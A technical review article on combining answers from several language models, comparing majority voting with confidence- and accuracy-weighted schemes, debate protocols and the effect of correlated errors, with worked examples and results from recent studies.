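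Self-consistency is a simple case. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on three quarters of two-option questions and a 10% chance on the rest. Its overall accuracy is 70%, so Condorcet's formula predicts 78% for a majority of three samples and nearly 100% for a very large number. The real figures are 74% and 75%, because taking more samples makes the right answer more likely to win on the easy questions but the wrong answer more likely to win on the others. In a version of the theorem that the encyclopedia gives to allow for this, accuracy still rises with group size but levels off at the share of cases in which the shared circumstances favor the truth.

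*Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of stock-market predictions from three language models, derives how correlated errors affect the accuracy of a majority vote. If each model has accuracy *p*, the majority's accuracy falls from 3*p*² − 2*p*³ when errors are independent to *p* when they are perfectly correlated. With *p* at 70% and a correlation of 0.5, the paper's derivation gives 71.4%, so the second and third voters add only 1.4 percentage points.

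Adding more voters does not solve the problem. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) treats each model as making an error when a hidden, normally distributed score falls below a threshold. If those scores have correlation *ρ* and every model has accuracy *α*, the error rate of an unlimited number of voters approaches

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

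where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For an accuracy of 70% and a correlation of 0.5, the limit is 23%. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) also finds an error rate that no committee size can remove. It adds that shared errors can change how large a majority a committee should require, particularly when wrongly accepting a claim and wrongly rejecting one have different costs.

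### Why log-odds

The log-odds rule comes from comparing how likely the observed votes would be under each answer. In the example above, suppose that A and B are equally likely beforehand, the models' errors are independent, and each stated confidence is calibrated. If A is right, the first model is right and the other two are wrong, which has probability 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.0855. If B is right, the probability is 0.05 × 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.0245. A is therefore 3.49 times as likely as B, so its probability is 78%. Taking logarithms turns the multiplications into additions, and ln 3.49 = 1.25 is the difference between the scores of 2.94 and 1.69.

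Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, state the corresponding theorem for voters with known accuracies. If errors are independent and the two options are equally likely beforehand, the group is most likely to be right when each vote is weighted by ln(acc/(1 − acc)), where acc is the voter's accuracy. In one example, two voters are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. Following one of the strong voters gives 90% accuracy, a majority vote gives 87.7%, and the optimal weights give 92.7%. Under these weights, the two strong voters decide the result when they agree, and a majority of the other three decides it when they don't.

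The optimal weights can also let one voter decide every result. With accuracies of 55%, 60% and 70%, the weights are 0.20, 0.41 and 0.85, so the third voter outweighs the other two together. If the first voter's accuracy rises to 65%, its weight becomes 0.62. The first two can then outvote the third, and the best rule is a plain majority.

Confidence can change with each answer, unlike accuracy weights, which stay the same from question to question. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* (Meyen, Sigg and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which one student thinks a suspect is innocent with 76% confidence, and two think the suspect is guilty with 51% confidence each. The majority verdict is guilty, but weighting each vote by the log-odds of its confidence gives a verdict of innocent with 75% confidence, because the two guilty votes are barely better than coin flips.

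If every vote has the same confidence, the log-odds rule chooses the same winner as a majority vote, and the confidence it assigns to that winner depends only on the margin. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) considers 14 independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time. The majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote splits 8 to 6. In that split, six votes on each side cancel out, leaving the same evidence as two advisers who agree.

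The log-odds calculation assumes that the stated confidences are calibrated. Suppose that the model answering A is right only 65% of the time when it states 95%, while the other two are calibrated. Replacing 95% with 65% reduces A's score from 2.94 to 0.62, so B wins with 1.69. A would still win after recalibration only if that model were right more than 84.5% of the time when it states 95%.

Errors in stated confidence distort the vote most near 100%, where log-odds rise steeply. One vote at 99% has a weight of 4.60, more than five votes at 70% combined (4.24). At 100% the weight is infinite. Meyen and colleagues let a completely certain person decide the vote, but discard both votes if two such people disagree. That convention would be risky for models that often state 100%, so a system should recalibrate or cap those numbers before taking the logarithm.

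### More than two options

Questions with more than two options need a different weight. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, derive the best weight for *K* options, assuming independent errors and random shuffling of the option labels:

$$w_i = \ln\frac{(K-1)\,\text{acc}_i}{1-\text{acc}_i}$$

With two options, this weight is the ordinary log-odds. With four, it is the log-odds plus ln 3, or 1.10. A model that is right 40% of the time on four-option questions does much better than chance, but its ordinary log-odds are −0.41, so without the added ln 3 its vote for B would count against B. Adding ln 3 makes the weight 0.69. A model that guesses at random is right 25% of the time and gets a weight of zero.

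The same correction works for stated confidence if the remaining probability is spread evenly over the other options. It also gives agreement more weight, because two models with independent errors seldom choose the same wrong option from a long list. In the worked example, A still wins on a four-option question, by 4.04 to 3.89, but B wins on a five-option question, by 4.47 to 4.33. If a common misconception leads models to the same wrong option, the formula gives their agreement too much weight.

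### When summing confidences makes a difference

Summing confidences is simpler than summing log-odds and is still used. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026), for example, chooses the answer with the highest total confidence across repeated samples from one model. But this rule often gives the same result as a majority vote.

Suppose three models each state at least 50% confidence, and two of them agree. Those two confidences add up to at least 100%, so the third model can at most tie, by stating 100% when the other two both state exactly 50%. Apart from that tie, adding up three models' confidences can change the result only when all three give different answers, in which case the highest confidence wins, or when some stated confidences are below 50%.

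Weighting votes by stated confidence has more chance of changing the result in a larger ensemble, but not much more if the models all state high confidence. Two votes at 95% beat three at 50%, by 1.90 to 1.50. But if every model states between 80% and 100%, as the early chat models that Xiong and colleagues tested mostly did, the runner-up can overtake the leading answer only when the leader has at least six votes. With fewer, weighting can only break ties, since even at five votes against four the runner-up can at most draw level at 4.00.

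Rescaling stated confidence before the vote lets it overturn smaller majorities. Zhang and colleagues gave weights of 3, 2 and 1 to answers that a model rated "Very confident", "Moderately confident" and "Uncertain", so one very confident answer beats two uncertain ones. The researchers chose these weights themselves rather than deriving them from measured accuracy.

Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, use an adjustable scale for repeated samples from one model. Each of the *m* answers gets the weight

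$$w_i = \frac{e^{c_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{c_j/T}}$$

The temperature *T* controls how much differences in confidence count. At a very high temperature, all the weights are nearly equal and the rule becomes a majority vote. At a temperature close to zero, the most confident answer gets nearly all the weight. In the worked example, the winner changes from A to B when *T* rises above 0.36. The researchers choose *T* using a tenth of their questions, separately for each model and each way of measuring confidence.

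### Confidence has to differ within a question

Weighting votes by confidence can improve the result only if right answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong answers to the same question. Taubenfeld and colleagues call this within-question discrimination. They give the example of a model that is right 95% of the time on easy questions and 5% of the time on hard ones, and gives those percentages as its confidence. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but all its answers to any one question have the same confidence, so weighting them doesn't change the result.

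AUROC would not reveal the problem either. If half the questions are easy and half are hard, this model has an AUROC of 0.95, because most of its right answers are to easy questions and most of its wrong ones to hard questions. High AUROC is useful for deciding which questions to send to a person, but a vote compares answers to the same question.

Taubenfeld and colleagues therefore compare only right and wrong answers to the same question. For each question *q*, let *R_q⁺* be the set of right answers and *R_q⁻* the set of wrong ones. Within-question discrimination is the share of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence:

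$$\text{WQD} = \frac{\sum_q \sum_{r \in R_q^+} \sum_{s \in R_q^-} [\,c(r) > c(s)\,]}{\sum_q |R_q^+|\,|R_q^-|}$$

The square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose three right answers to a question have confidences of 80%, 60% and 60%, and two wrong ones have 70% and 50%. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives six pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in four of them, so the score is 67%. Random confidences without ties would score 50% on average.

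The researchers sampled 30 answers to each question from nine open models. Confidence stated on a scale from 0 to 100 had a within-question discrimination of 56.1%. When they asked the model to rate its answer 0 or 1 and used the probability it gave to 1 as the confidence, discrimination was 62.3%. Using the 0 or 1 rating itself gave the lowest expected calibration error after temperature scaling, 0.005, but also the lowest within-question discrimination, 52.2%.

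Giving right answers even modestly more weight than wrong ones could save many samples. Taubenfeld and colleagues calculate that if a model chooses correctly between two answers 60% of the time, a majority vote needs 40 samples to reach 90% accuracy. If right answers counted twice as much as wrong ones, fewer than 10 samples would be enough.

When the votes come from different models, differences in how they use the confidence scale also affect the result. Suppose three models voting on two-option questions always stated 60.1%, 87.9% and 76.5%, the averages from the marking study by Corsi and colleagues. If votes were weighted by log-odds, the weights would be 0.41, 1.98 and 1.18, and the second model would decide every question because its weight is more than the other two combined (1.59). If each model were right 70% of the time with independent errors, a majority vote would have 78% accuracy,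 while the log-odds vote would have the second model's 70%.

Weighting each model by its measured accuracy avoids this error. Those three models would get equal weights, so the result would be a majority vote. Accuracy weights are a sensible fallback when stated confidence is uninformative, but they can't show which of a model's answers deserve more trust.

*Specialists Outperform Generalists in Ensemble Classification* (Meyen, Göppert and colleagues, 2021) compares two kinds of independent, calibrated voter that are both right 70% of the time on two-option questions. A "generalist" always states 70% confidence. A "specialist" is certain and right on 40% of questions, and guesses with 50% confidence on the rest. Three generalists reach 78% accuracy as a group. Three specialists can be wrong only when all three are guessing, which happens on 0.6³ = 21.6% of questions, and the group is still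 right on half of those, so its accuracy is 89%. These are the worst and best possible results for three such voters under the log-odds rule, so the way confidence varies can change the group's accuracy by up to 11 percentage points even when individual accuracy is the same.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The log-odds rule also assumes that each vote brings new evidence. In the group-decision experiment by Meyen and colleagues, groups of three students had to decide whether a series of red and blue disks came from a fair coin or from one that gives red 60% of the time. Each vote brought new evidence because each student in a group saw a different series from the same coin.

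After four reds and one blue, the coin is 62% likely to be the biased one. If two students each see a different series with those totals, adding their log-odds correctly gives 73%. If both see the same series, the second student adds no evidence and the right answer remains 62%, but adding their log-odds still gives 73%.

Two models that repeat a claim from the same source create the same problem, as do two models that have read each other's reasoning in a debate. Elahi and colleagues correct for it with a discount *w* between 0 and 1. If *ℓ₁* and *ℓ₂* are the log-odds of the two models' confidences, the confidence in the final answer is

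$$c = \begin{cases} \sigma\bigl(w(\ell_1+\ell_2)\bigr) & \text{if the models agree} \\ \sigma\bigl(w\,|\ell_1-\ell_2|\bigr) & \text{if they disagree} \end{cases}$$

where *σ* turns log-odds back into a probability. A *w* of 1 treats the models as independent. For the two students who watched the same series, a *w* of 0.5 restores the correct 62%. Elahi and colleagues fit the discount on questions with known answers, and the median value in their debates was 0.65.

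Applying the same discount to every vote can't change the winner, because it multiplies all the scores by the same positive number. In the original example, a discount of *w* = 0.65 reduces A's score from 2.94 to 1.91 and B's from 1.69 to 1.10. A still wins, but the ensemble's confidence falls from 78% to 69%. This is the same as applying temperature scaling to the ensemble's final confidence, with *T* = 1/*w*.

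Discounting votes changes the winner only if some votes are discounted more than others. Suppose one model answers A with a recalibrated confidence of 75%, which gives A a score of 1.10. Two independent models answering B at 70% give B a score of 1.69, so B wins. If those two models only repeat the same evidence, they should count as one vote worth 0.85, and A wins. Applying the same discount to all three votes would leave B ahead in both cases.

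Elahi and colleagues' other method, weighted stream voting, can make this kind of correction. It fits one weight to each model's answer before the debate and another to its answer afterward. Shapley and Grofman suggest dividing voters into blocs, so that errors are related within a bloc but roughly independent between blocs. Each bloc reaches its own decision, which gets a log-odds weight based on the bloc's measured accuracy.

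Neither method can add evidence that is missing from the votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine models provided only about 2.2 independent votes, and concludes that no weighting could raise that number to three. A designer cannot identify blocs from frequent agreement alone, because accurate models agree often even when their errors are independent. To find blocs, the designer needs to test the models on questions with known answers and check whether they get the same ones wrong.

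## Does counting confidence let better answers win?

Weighting votes by confidence can change the majority's answer, sometimes from wrong to right and sometimes from right to wrong. Accuracy shows only the net effect. If it rises by one point on 100 questions, the weights may have corrected one wrong answer and overturned no right ones, or corrected ten and overturned nine. Most experiments on language models report only this net effect, so they show whether confidence helped overall but not how often it overruled a correct majority.

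Some experiments also change more than the weights. To isolate the effect of the weights, a researcher has to count the same answers both with and without them.

### Repeated samples from one model

Taubenfeld and colleagues ran that kind of test on nine open models with 2 to 123 billion parameters. The models answered about 17,000 questions 30 times each. The questions covered math, general knowledge and reasoning puzzles. Each model rated an answer only after finishing it, so asking for a rating couldn't change the answer. The researchers then drew random sets of five or ten answers from the 30 and counted each set both ways.

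The table compares four sources of confidence. The first two are ratings the model writes out. The third is the average probability of the tokens in the whole response, and the fourth is the probability the model gives to "1" when it rates its answer 0 or 1. ECE and Brier scores are calculated after temperature scaling. The last two columns are for sets of ten answers.

| Confidence | ECE | Brier score | Within-question discrimination | Unweighted answers needed to match ten weighted ones | Relative gain in accuracy |
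|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated rating, 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 0.187 | 52.2% | 11.1 | 0.2% |
| Stated rating, 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 0.173 | 56.1% | 14.4 | 0.4% |
| Probability of the response | 0.090 | 0.192 | 59.0% | 14.6 | 0.8% |
| Probability of a "1" rating | 0.030 | 0.182 | 62.3% | 18.6 | 1.1% |

The best-calibrated signal was the least useful for voting. A rating with just two values can match accuracy closely on average and still give nearly every answer to a question the same weight. The 0-to-100 rating had the best Brier score, but it wasn't the most useful signal either. Only within-question discrimination ranked the four signals in order of usefulness.

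All four signals helped, but the gains in accuracy were small. A relative gain of 0.4% would raise an accuracy of 70% to about 70.3%. The saving in computation was larger, because a majority vote improves slowly as it gets more samples. Ten answers weighted by the 0-to-100 rating did as well as about 14 unweighted ones, and the rating adds only about 20 tokens to a response that usually has hundreds. The true savings are probably somewhat larger than the table shows, because the researchers entered 31 when even 30 unweighted answers fell short.

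The best signal in the table requires token probabilities. An ensemble that can only ask models to state their confidence as a number would get the gains in the second row.

Taubenfeld and colleagues also tried using the best confidence signal only to break ties. This raised accuracy by 1.3% with five answers and 0.7% with ten, compared with 1.6% and 1.1% for full weighting. Most of the benefit of full weighting therefore came from breaking ties. Overturning majorities added a net 0.3% with five answers and 0.4% with ten.

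Taking the single most confident answer lowered accuracy by 1.9% with five answers and by 4.5% with ten. The most confident of ten answers was therefore about as accurate as a majority vote over five or six. With more answers, there are more chances for a wrong one to have the highest confidence.

The temperature *T* in the weighting formula given in the previous section matters for a similar reason. The 0-to-100 rating gave the gains above when *T* was fitted, but it lowered accuracy by 1.4% with ten answers and by 2.6% with 30 when *T* was left at 1. This is probably because, at *T* = 1 on a 100-point scale, an answer rated 95 counts about 148 times as much as one rated 90, so the rule nearly always picks the highest-rated answer. Using the plain ratings as weights did not lower accuracy, but it raised it by only 0.1% with 30 answers.

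The study doesn't count how many right and wrong majorities the weights overturned. For a different purpose, the researchers examined 90 of these cases, each a set of three answers for which exactly one of the two voting rules gave the right result. They chose 45 sets where the majority vote was right and 45 where it was wrong, so the split can't show which outcome was more common.

Two doctoral students then read one response from each set, without knowing its confidence or whether it was right, and marked signs of poor reasoning. They found such signs in 67% of the low-confidence responses and 33% of the high-confidence ones. Low confidence was more common when the reasoning led to an answer that wasn't among the options or when the model left out a necessary calculation, but not when the model wavered between several plausible options. So within one question, confidence partly reflects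 visible flaws in the reasoning, which may help explain why it can distinguish between answers from the same model.

### Three prompts for gpt-4.1-nano

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger gain when they tested gpt-4.1-nano in a study published in August 2026. They sampled the model 16 times per question on eight classification tasks, such as judging grammar, matching paraphrases and answering exam questions.

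| What the prompt asks for | Weight of each answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 1 | 73.11% |
| Answer and one of three verbal levels | 3, 2 or 1 | 75.31% |
| Answer and a score from 0 to 10 | The score | 78.30% |

The test can't establish whether the weights caused the 5.2-point gain for numeric scores, though it would be remarkable if they did. Each row uses a different prompt and therefore a different set of 16 answers. The researchers don't report the result of an equal-weight vote on the answers from the second and third prompts, so the effect of the weights can't be separated from the effect of the different answers.

 

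The evidence is mixed. As described earlier, asking for confidence didn't change the average accuracy of the 30 open models in the same paper, but gpt-4.1-nano was not one of them. The size of the gain also raises doubts, because it is a relative improvement of about 7%, while Taubenfeld and colleagues gained less than 1% from stated ratings when they recounted identical answers.

The result for verbal levels is even harder to attribute to the weights. The levels had an entropy (a measure of how varied they were) of 0.44, compared with 1.69 for the numeric scores. With three levels to choose from, 0.44 means the model gave the same one most of the time. The weights could therefore rarely change which answer won, yet accuracy rose by 2.2 points. Some of that rise may come from different answers or from chance.

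Zhang and colleagues present the test only as an illustration. Recounting the stored answers with equal weights would settle the question without new queries to the model. The paper reports three accuracies but not which answers the weights overturned.

### ReConcile

When the votes come from different models, weights can also correct for differences between them. *RECONCILE* (Chen, Saha and Bansal, 2023) was an early and influential attempt at this. ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Claude 2 each gave an answer, an explanation and a confidence, then discussed the question for up to three rounds. The discussion included the stated confidences, so they may have changed the answers before any vote.

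The models nearly always stated high confidence, so the researchers spread the numbers out before using them as weights:

| Stated confidence | Weight |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 |
| 90% to just under 100% | 0.8 |
| 80% to just under 90% | 0.5 |
| Above 60% but under 80% | 0.3 |
| 60% or less | 0.1 |

Suppose one model gives an answer with 95% confidence and two others agree on a different answer with 75% confidence each. If the system adds up the raw confidences, the pair's answer wins by 1.50 to 0.95. If it first rescales 95% to 0.8 and 75% to 0.3, the single model's answer wins by 0.8 to 0.6.

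On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, following the most confident model gave 74.7% accuracy, a majority vote 77.1%, and the rescaled weights 79.0%. The order matches the results from repeated samples, but these figures come from 100 questions, so the rescaled weights' lead over the majority vote is about two questions. Standard deviations between runs ranged from 0.5 to 2.1 points.

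In a separate comparison, rescaling the confidences raised the score by only one percentage point on each task, from 78% to 79% on StrategyQA and from 84% to 85% on grade-school math. The researchers chose their weights after trying five sets on these two tasks, and the best set's scores match the system's main results. They therefore seem to have chosen and tested the weights on the same questions, which would slightly favor the chosen set.

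Using different models improved accuracy more than using their confidence did. When Chen and colleagues replaced the three models with three copies of ChatGPT, accuracy on StrategyQA fell from 79.0% to 72.2%. When they removed confidence from both the discussion and the vote, it fell only to 77.7%. They don't report how often the confidence weights overturned a majority.

### Weights from scored forecasts

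*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) uses models' stated confidence by adapting a method that the risk analyst Roger Cooke developed for panels of human experts. In Cooke's method, each expert's influence depends on how good their probabilities were on questions with known answers.

Each model states a probability for every option. The researchers set aside a fifth of the questions in each subject as test questions, and look up the probability that model *i* gave to the right answer *y_j* of each one. The model's weight is then

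$$w_i \propto \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ln p_i(y_j)\right)$$

where *N* is the number of test questions in the subject. The right-hand side is the geometric mean of those probabilities. A model that gave the right answers 90% and 40% scores 60%. One that gave them 90% and 1% scores only 9.5%, so a single confident mistake is expensive. The ensemble multiplies each model's probabilities by its weight, adds them up for each option, and picks the option with the highest total.

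The first panel consists of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4. The second adds four weaker models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-OSS 20B and two Qwen 3.5 models. The table gives accuracy on the remaining questions, averaged over five random splits. Every rule uses the same stated probabilities, so differences in accuracy come only from how the rules combine them.

| Rule | Three models, MMLU | Three models, MMLU-Pro | Seven models, MMLU | Seven models, MMLU-Pro |
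|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 93.75% | 87.77% | 93.62% | 87.97% |
| Majority vote | 94.19% | 86.99% | 92.27% | 84.22% |
| Stated probabilities, equal weights | 93.86% | 86.02% | 92.10% | 83.81% |
| Weights from accuracy, by subject | 94.14% | 86.45% | 92.72% | 85.30% |
| Weights from scored probabilities, one per model | 94.17% | 86.86% | 93.66% | 86.99% |
| Weights from scored probabilities, by subject | 94.04% | 88.03% | 94.27% | 87.78% |

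Adding up the stated probabilities without correcting for each model's quality did slightly worse than a majority vote in all four tests. The models' confidence in their current answers therefore didn't help by itself. The improvement came from using their past confidence, together with an answer key, to decide how much weight to give each model.

With three models, the benefit was small or absent. On MMLU, the subject weights were 0.15 points behind the majority vote, which is within the variation between splits. They gained one point on MMLU-Pro, where the models were less evenly matched than intended, with GPT-5.4 getting only 74% right against 88% for Claude. The prompt asked only for a list of probabilities, so the models couldn't write out any reasoning, which may have lowered some of their scores.

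With seven models, the subject weights beat the majority vote by 2.0 points on MMLU and 3.6 on MMLU-Pro. But on MMLU-Pro, Claude alone was slightly better than the weighted panel. Adding the four weaker models had lowered the majority vote's accuracy from 87.0% to 84.2%, and most of the gain from the weights made up for that loss.

Weights based on the models' geometric means can favor a less accurate model if it makes fewer confident mistakes. Qwen3.5 35B was right on 69% of the MMLU-Pro questions and DeepSeek V3.2 on 62%. Yet Qwen's geometric mean was about 17% and DeepSeek's about 20%, because Qwen gave a wrong answer with more than 70% confidence on 24% of the questions, against 13% for DeepSeek. On these overall scores, DeepSeek would get the larger weight. This makes sense when the ensemble adds up probabilities, since a confident mistake harms the total more than a hesitant one.

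The table overstates the advantage of scoring probabilities over measuring accuracy. Zheng and Zhang say their accuracy weights use the same kind of exponential formula, with accuracy in place of the average logarithm. If so, a model that is right 88% of the time counts only about 1.3 times as much as one that is right 62% of the time, which is close to equal weighting. Under the scored probabilities, Claude would count about 2.7 times as much as DeepSeek. Some of the advantage may therefore come from steeper weights. Comparing probability scoring with the log-odds weights from the previous section would be a stronger test.

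Weighting also reduced confident errors on MMLU-Pro. With subject weights, the seven-model panel was wrong with more than 70% confidence on 1.8% of questions. With a majority vote, using the share of votes as confidence, the figure was 5.0%. But averaging probabilities also lowers confidence in right answers. The weighted panel's ECE was 0.173, compared with 0.074 for the majority vote, so its confidence would need recalibrating before use. The study gives no count of overturned answers.

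### Panels with deliberately unreliable members

Zheng and Zhang also added artificial voters to their panels. Some gave random probabilities, some always chose the same option, and some put high confidence on a wrong answer. As the number of these voters grew, the majority vote lost accuracy quickly. Accuracy fell much less when voters were weighted by their performance on the test questions, because those that did badly had little influence afterward. One weight per model did nearly as well as separate weights for each subject, since these voters were bad in every subject.

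The researchers then added five artificial voters to the three real models. The artificial voters were usually reliable but confidently wrong about economics. The table gives accuracy on MMLU-Pro.

| Rule | Economics | All subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probabilities, equal weights | 67.4% | 92.2% |
| Majority vote | 71.6% | 93.3% |
| Weights from scored probabilities, one per model | 84.7% | 94.6% |
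| Weights from accuracy, by subject | 85.8% | 96.6% |
| Weights from scored probabilities, by subject | 88.9% | 97.4% |

Equal weights did worst because they let the artificial voters' high confidence count in full. A single weight per model couldn't reduce those voters' influence in economics without also reducing it in the subjects where they were useful. The scores for all subjects are higher than any real model achieved because the researchers built the artificial voters to know most of the answers. The test shows that subject weights can find a known kind of fault, but it doesn't measure how often real models fail in this way.

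### Gating and fusion over 30 model pairs

Elahi and colleagues' June 2026 protocol uses confidence twice, first to decide whether a model should keep the answer it gave before a debate, and then to choose between two models.

1. Each model answers the question, explains its answer and rates its confidence three times on a 0-to-10 scale. The system averages the ratings and recalibrates the result.
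2. Each model reads the other's answer and explanation, then answers and rates itself again.
3. For each model, the system compares the log-odds of its confidence before and after the debate. It accepts the new answer only if the increase exceeds that model's threshold. This is the gate.
4. If the two remaining answers agree, the system returns that answer. If they differ, it returns the one with the higher confidence.
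5. The system combines the two confidences into one for the final answer, using the discounted log-odds formula from the previous section. This is the fusion.

Suppose the first model answers A at 60%, then switches to B at 65% after the debate. The second model answers B throughout, and its confidence rises from 70% to 85%. Both thresholds are 0.5. The first model's log-odds rise by only 0.21, so it goes back to A at 60%. The second model's rise by 0.89, so it keeps B at 85%. B wins, and with a discount of 0.65, the final confidence is 70%. Without the gate, the models would have agreed on B, and the final confidence would have been 82%. The gate kept the first model's small rise in confidence from counting as strong support for B, though the answer was the same either way.

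The researchers tested six pairs of open models on each of five datasets, 30 pairs in all. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions, and the MMLU questions are at college level. In VAST and EZStance, models judge whether a text is for or against something, and in HatEval they judge whether a post is hate speech. The table shows the change in F1, a score similar to accuracy, compared with the better single model before any debate.

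| Dataset | Debate | Debate only if the models disagree | More confident model after debate | Gating and fusion | Weighted stream voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | −4.8 | −0.2 | −5.3 | +0.5 | +1.3 |
| VAST | −6.0 | −2.2 | −6.2 | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| EZStance | −8.2 | −0.6 | −7.3 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| HatEval | −3.3 | +4.8 | −2.8 | +3.4 | +2.0 |
| MMLU | +4.4 | +3.1 | +4.4 | +3.4 | +3.8 |

Debate by itself lowered the score on four of the five datasets. Choosing the more confident model afterward didn't reverse the losses, since both models might already have switched to a wrong answer. The gate avoids most of these losses because it can restore an answer from before the debate. Weighted stream voting, which sums the weighted log-odds of all four answers, also avoids most of them.

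Averaged over the datasets, gating and fusion gained 1.2 points over the better single model, and weighted stream voting gained 1.3. Debating only when the models disagreed gained 1.0 without using confidence. These results therefore give only weak support for using confidence to pick the answer.

The protocol did more to improve the confidence of the final answer. On the ranking score that Tian and colleagues also used (average accuracy after discarding the least confident answers), gating and fusion beat the better single model in 26 of 30 pairs, with a median gain of 4.7 points, and beat debate limited to disagreements in 27 pairs, with a median gain of 2.2 points. A system could use this confidence to decide which answers to send to a person.

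Most of this improvement seems to come from combining two independent opinions, which does not require a debate. Elahi and colleagues also applied the fusion step directly to the two original answers. The full protocol ranked answers better than this by a median of only 0.45 points with stated confidence and 0.08 points with token probabilities, and the second difference was not statistically significant. With stated confidence, the gate without fusion was 2.1 points behind the full protocol. The researchers write that each part alone is substantially less effective, but their figures support that only for the gate.

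These results are also only totals. The study doesn't separate the right answers that the gate rescued from the useful corrections that it blocked.

### Inferring reliability from agreement

The methods that gave models different weights all relied on questions with known answers. In *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026) estimate each model's reliability without using known answers or asking the models for their confidence. They assume that a model that often agrees with reliable models is probably reliable too.

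A standard statistical procedure called expectation maximization can resolve this apparent circularity by repeating two steps. First, it uses the current estimate of each model's reliability to calculate how likely each proposed answer is to be right. Then it sets each model's reliability to the average probability that its answers are right. It stops when the estimates no longer change.

Suppose the current accuracy estimates are 80% for one model and 60% for two others. The first model answers A and the other two answer B. If these are the only possible answers, equally likely beforehand, and the models' errors are independent, A has a 64% chance of being right. The first model gets 0.64 credit for this question and the others get 0.36 each. Averaging each model's credits over all the questions gives its next estimate. The final weights use the previous section's log-odds formula for several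 options, with these estimates in place of measured accuracy.

The experiment tested nine small models, each with at most 3 billion parameters, on 1,560 questions. The method reached 76.9% accuracy, 2.0 percentage points better than the best single model (95% interval 0.5 to 3.6). Weights fitted to known answers did not significantly improve on this method.

Rozza and colleagues found that using each model's full distribution over the answers, instead of only its first choice, added 8.4 points over a majority vote, and weighting the models added another 5.5. These figures imply that a plain majority vote got about 63%, far below the best single model's 75%.

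The first part contrasts with the panels of Zheng and Zhang, where using full distributions with equal weights did slightly worse than a majority vote. Rozza and colleagues took their distributions from token probabilities on multiple-choice questions and from repeated samples on math problems, while Zheng and Zhang asked the models to state them. The models also differed greatly in size and ability, so we can't tell from these two studies which difference matters.

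Inferring reliability this way has two limits. The estimates, like weights from measured accuracy, are the same for every question. The method also assumes that the models' errors are independent given the right answer, so if several models repeat the same mistake, their agreement makes all of them look more reliable. The headline results are accuracies, which don't show how many correct majorities the weights overturned.

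### When weighting helped

Weighting improved most on a majority vote when the models were unequal. In the four tests by Zheng and Zhang, its advantage grew with the gap between the best and worst models:

| Panel and questions | Gap between best and worst model | Gain over majority vote | Gain over best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, MMLU | 8.5 points | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| Three models, MMLU-Pro | 14.2 points | +1.0 | +0.3 |
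| Seven models, MMLU | 20.1 points | +2.0 | +0.7 |
| Seven models, MMLU-Pro | 26.1 points | +3.6 | −0.2 |

The last column shows why a large gain over a majority vote can mislead. When the models are more unequal, the weights help more, but the case for using only the best model is also stronger. An ensemble can beat its best member when the others are strong in different areas. In the panel of nine small models, for instance, one of the weakest overall was the best at math.

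For a single model, the benefit of counting confidence depended on within-question discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right from wrong answers to the same question. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that stated ratings separated them only slightly, which fits the small gains they measured.

Most of the successful methods also needed questions with known answers, though the number depended on what they had to estimate. Taubenfeld and colleagues fitted a single temperature for each model and type of confidence. Elahi and colleagues fitted thresholds, weights and corrections on between 195 and 2,354 questions per dataset. Zheng and Zhang varied the number for seven models on MMLU-Pro. With five known answers per subject, giving each model a separate weight for each subject produced 85.9% accuracy, while giving it one overall weight produced 86.5%. With fifty, separate weights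 produced 87.4% and overall weights 86.8%. A designer with few known answers should therefore estimate one weight for each model before estimating its strengths in each subject.

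## When most models agree, can they still be confidently wrong?

Yes, they can. Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so a large majority, or even a unanimous vote, can be wrong far more often than it would be if the models erred independently.

### Why different models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the multiple-choice answers of hundreds of models on two public leaderboards. It considers only questions that both models in a pair got wrong, since two accurate models will often agree because both are right. On the Helm leaderboard, where each question has three wrong options, the average pair chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among those options at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options,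 the average pair matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

Pairs of models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture shared more errors. Pairs of accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed.

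These figures are compatible with the much lower one from Tan and colleagues, who found that a second model consistently repeated the first model's error only 9.6% of the time. Their denominator also includes the questions that the second model got right.

The usual explanation for models agreeing on a wrong answer is that developers train them on much of the same text, so they all learn the same common misconceptions. A majority vote can then be more likely than a single model to choose a misconception. *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026) found that, on TruthfulQA questions that offered a plausible falsehood and a noncommittal option, a majority vote chose the falsehood 36.4% of the time, compared with 33.7% for the best single model.

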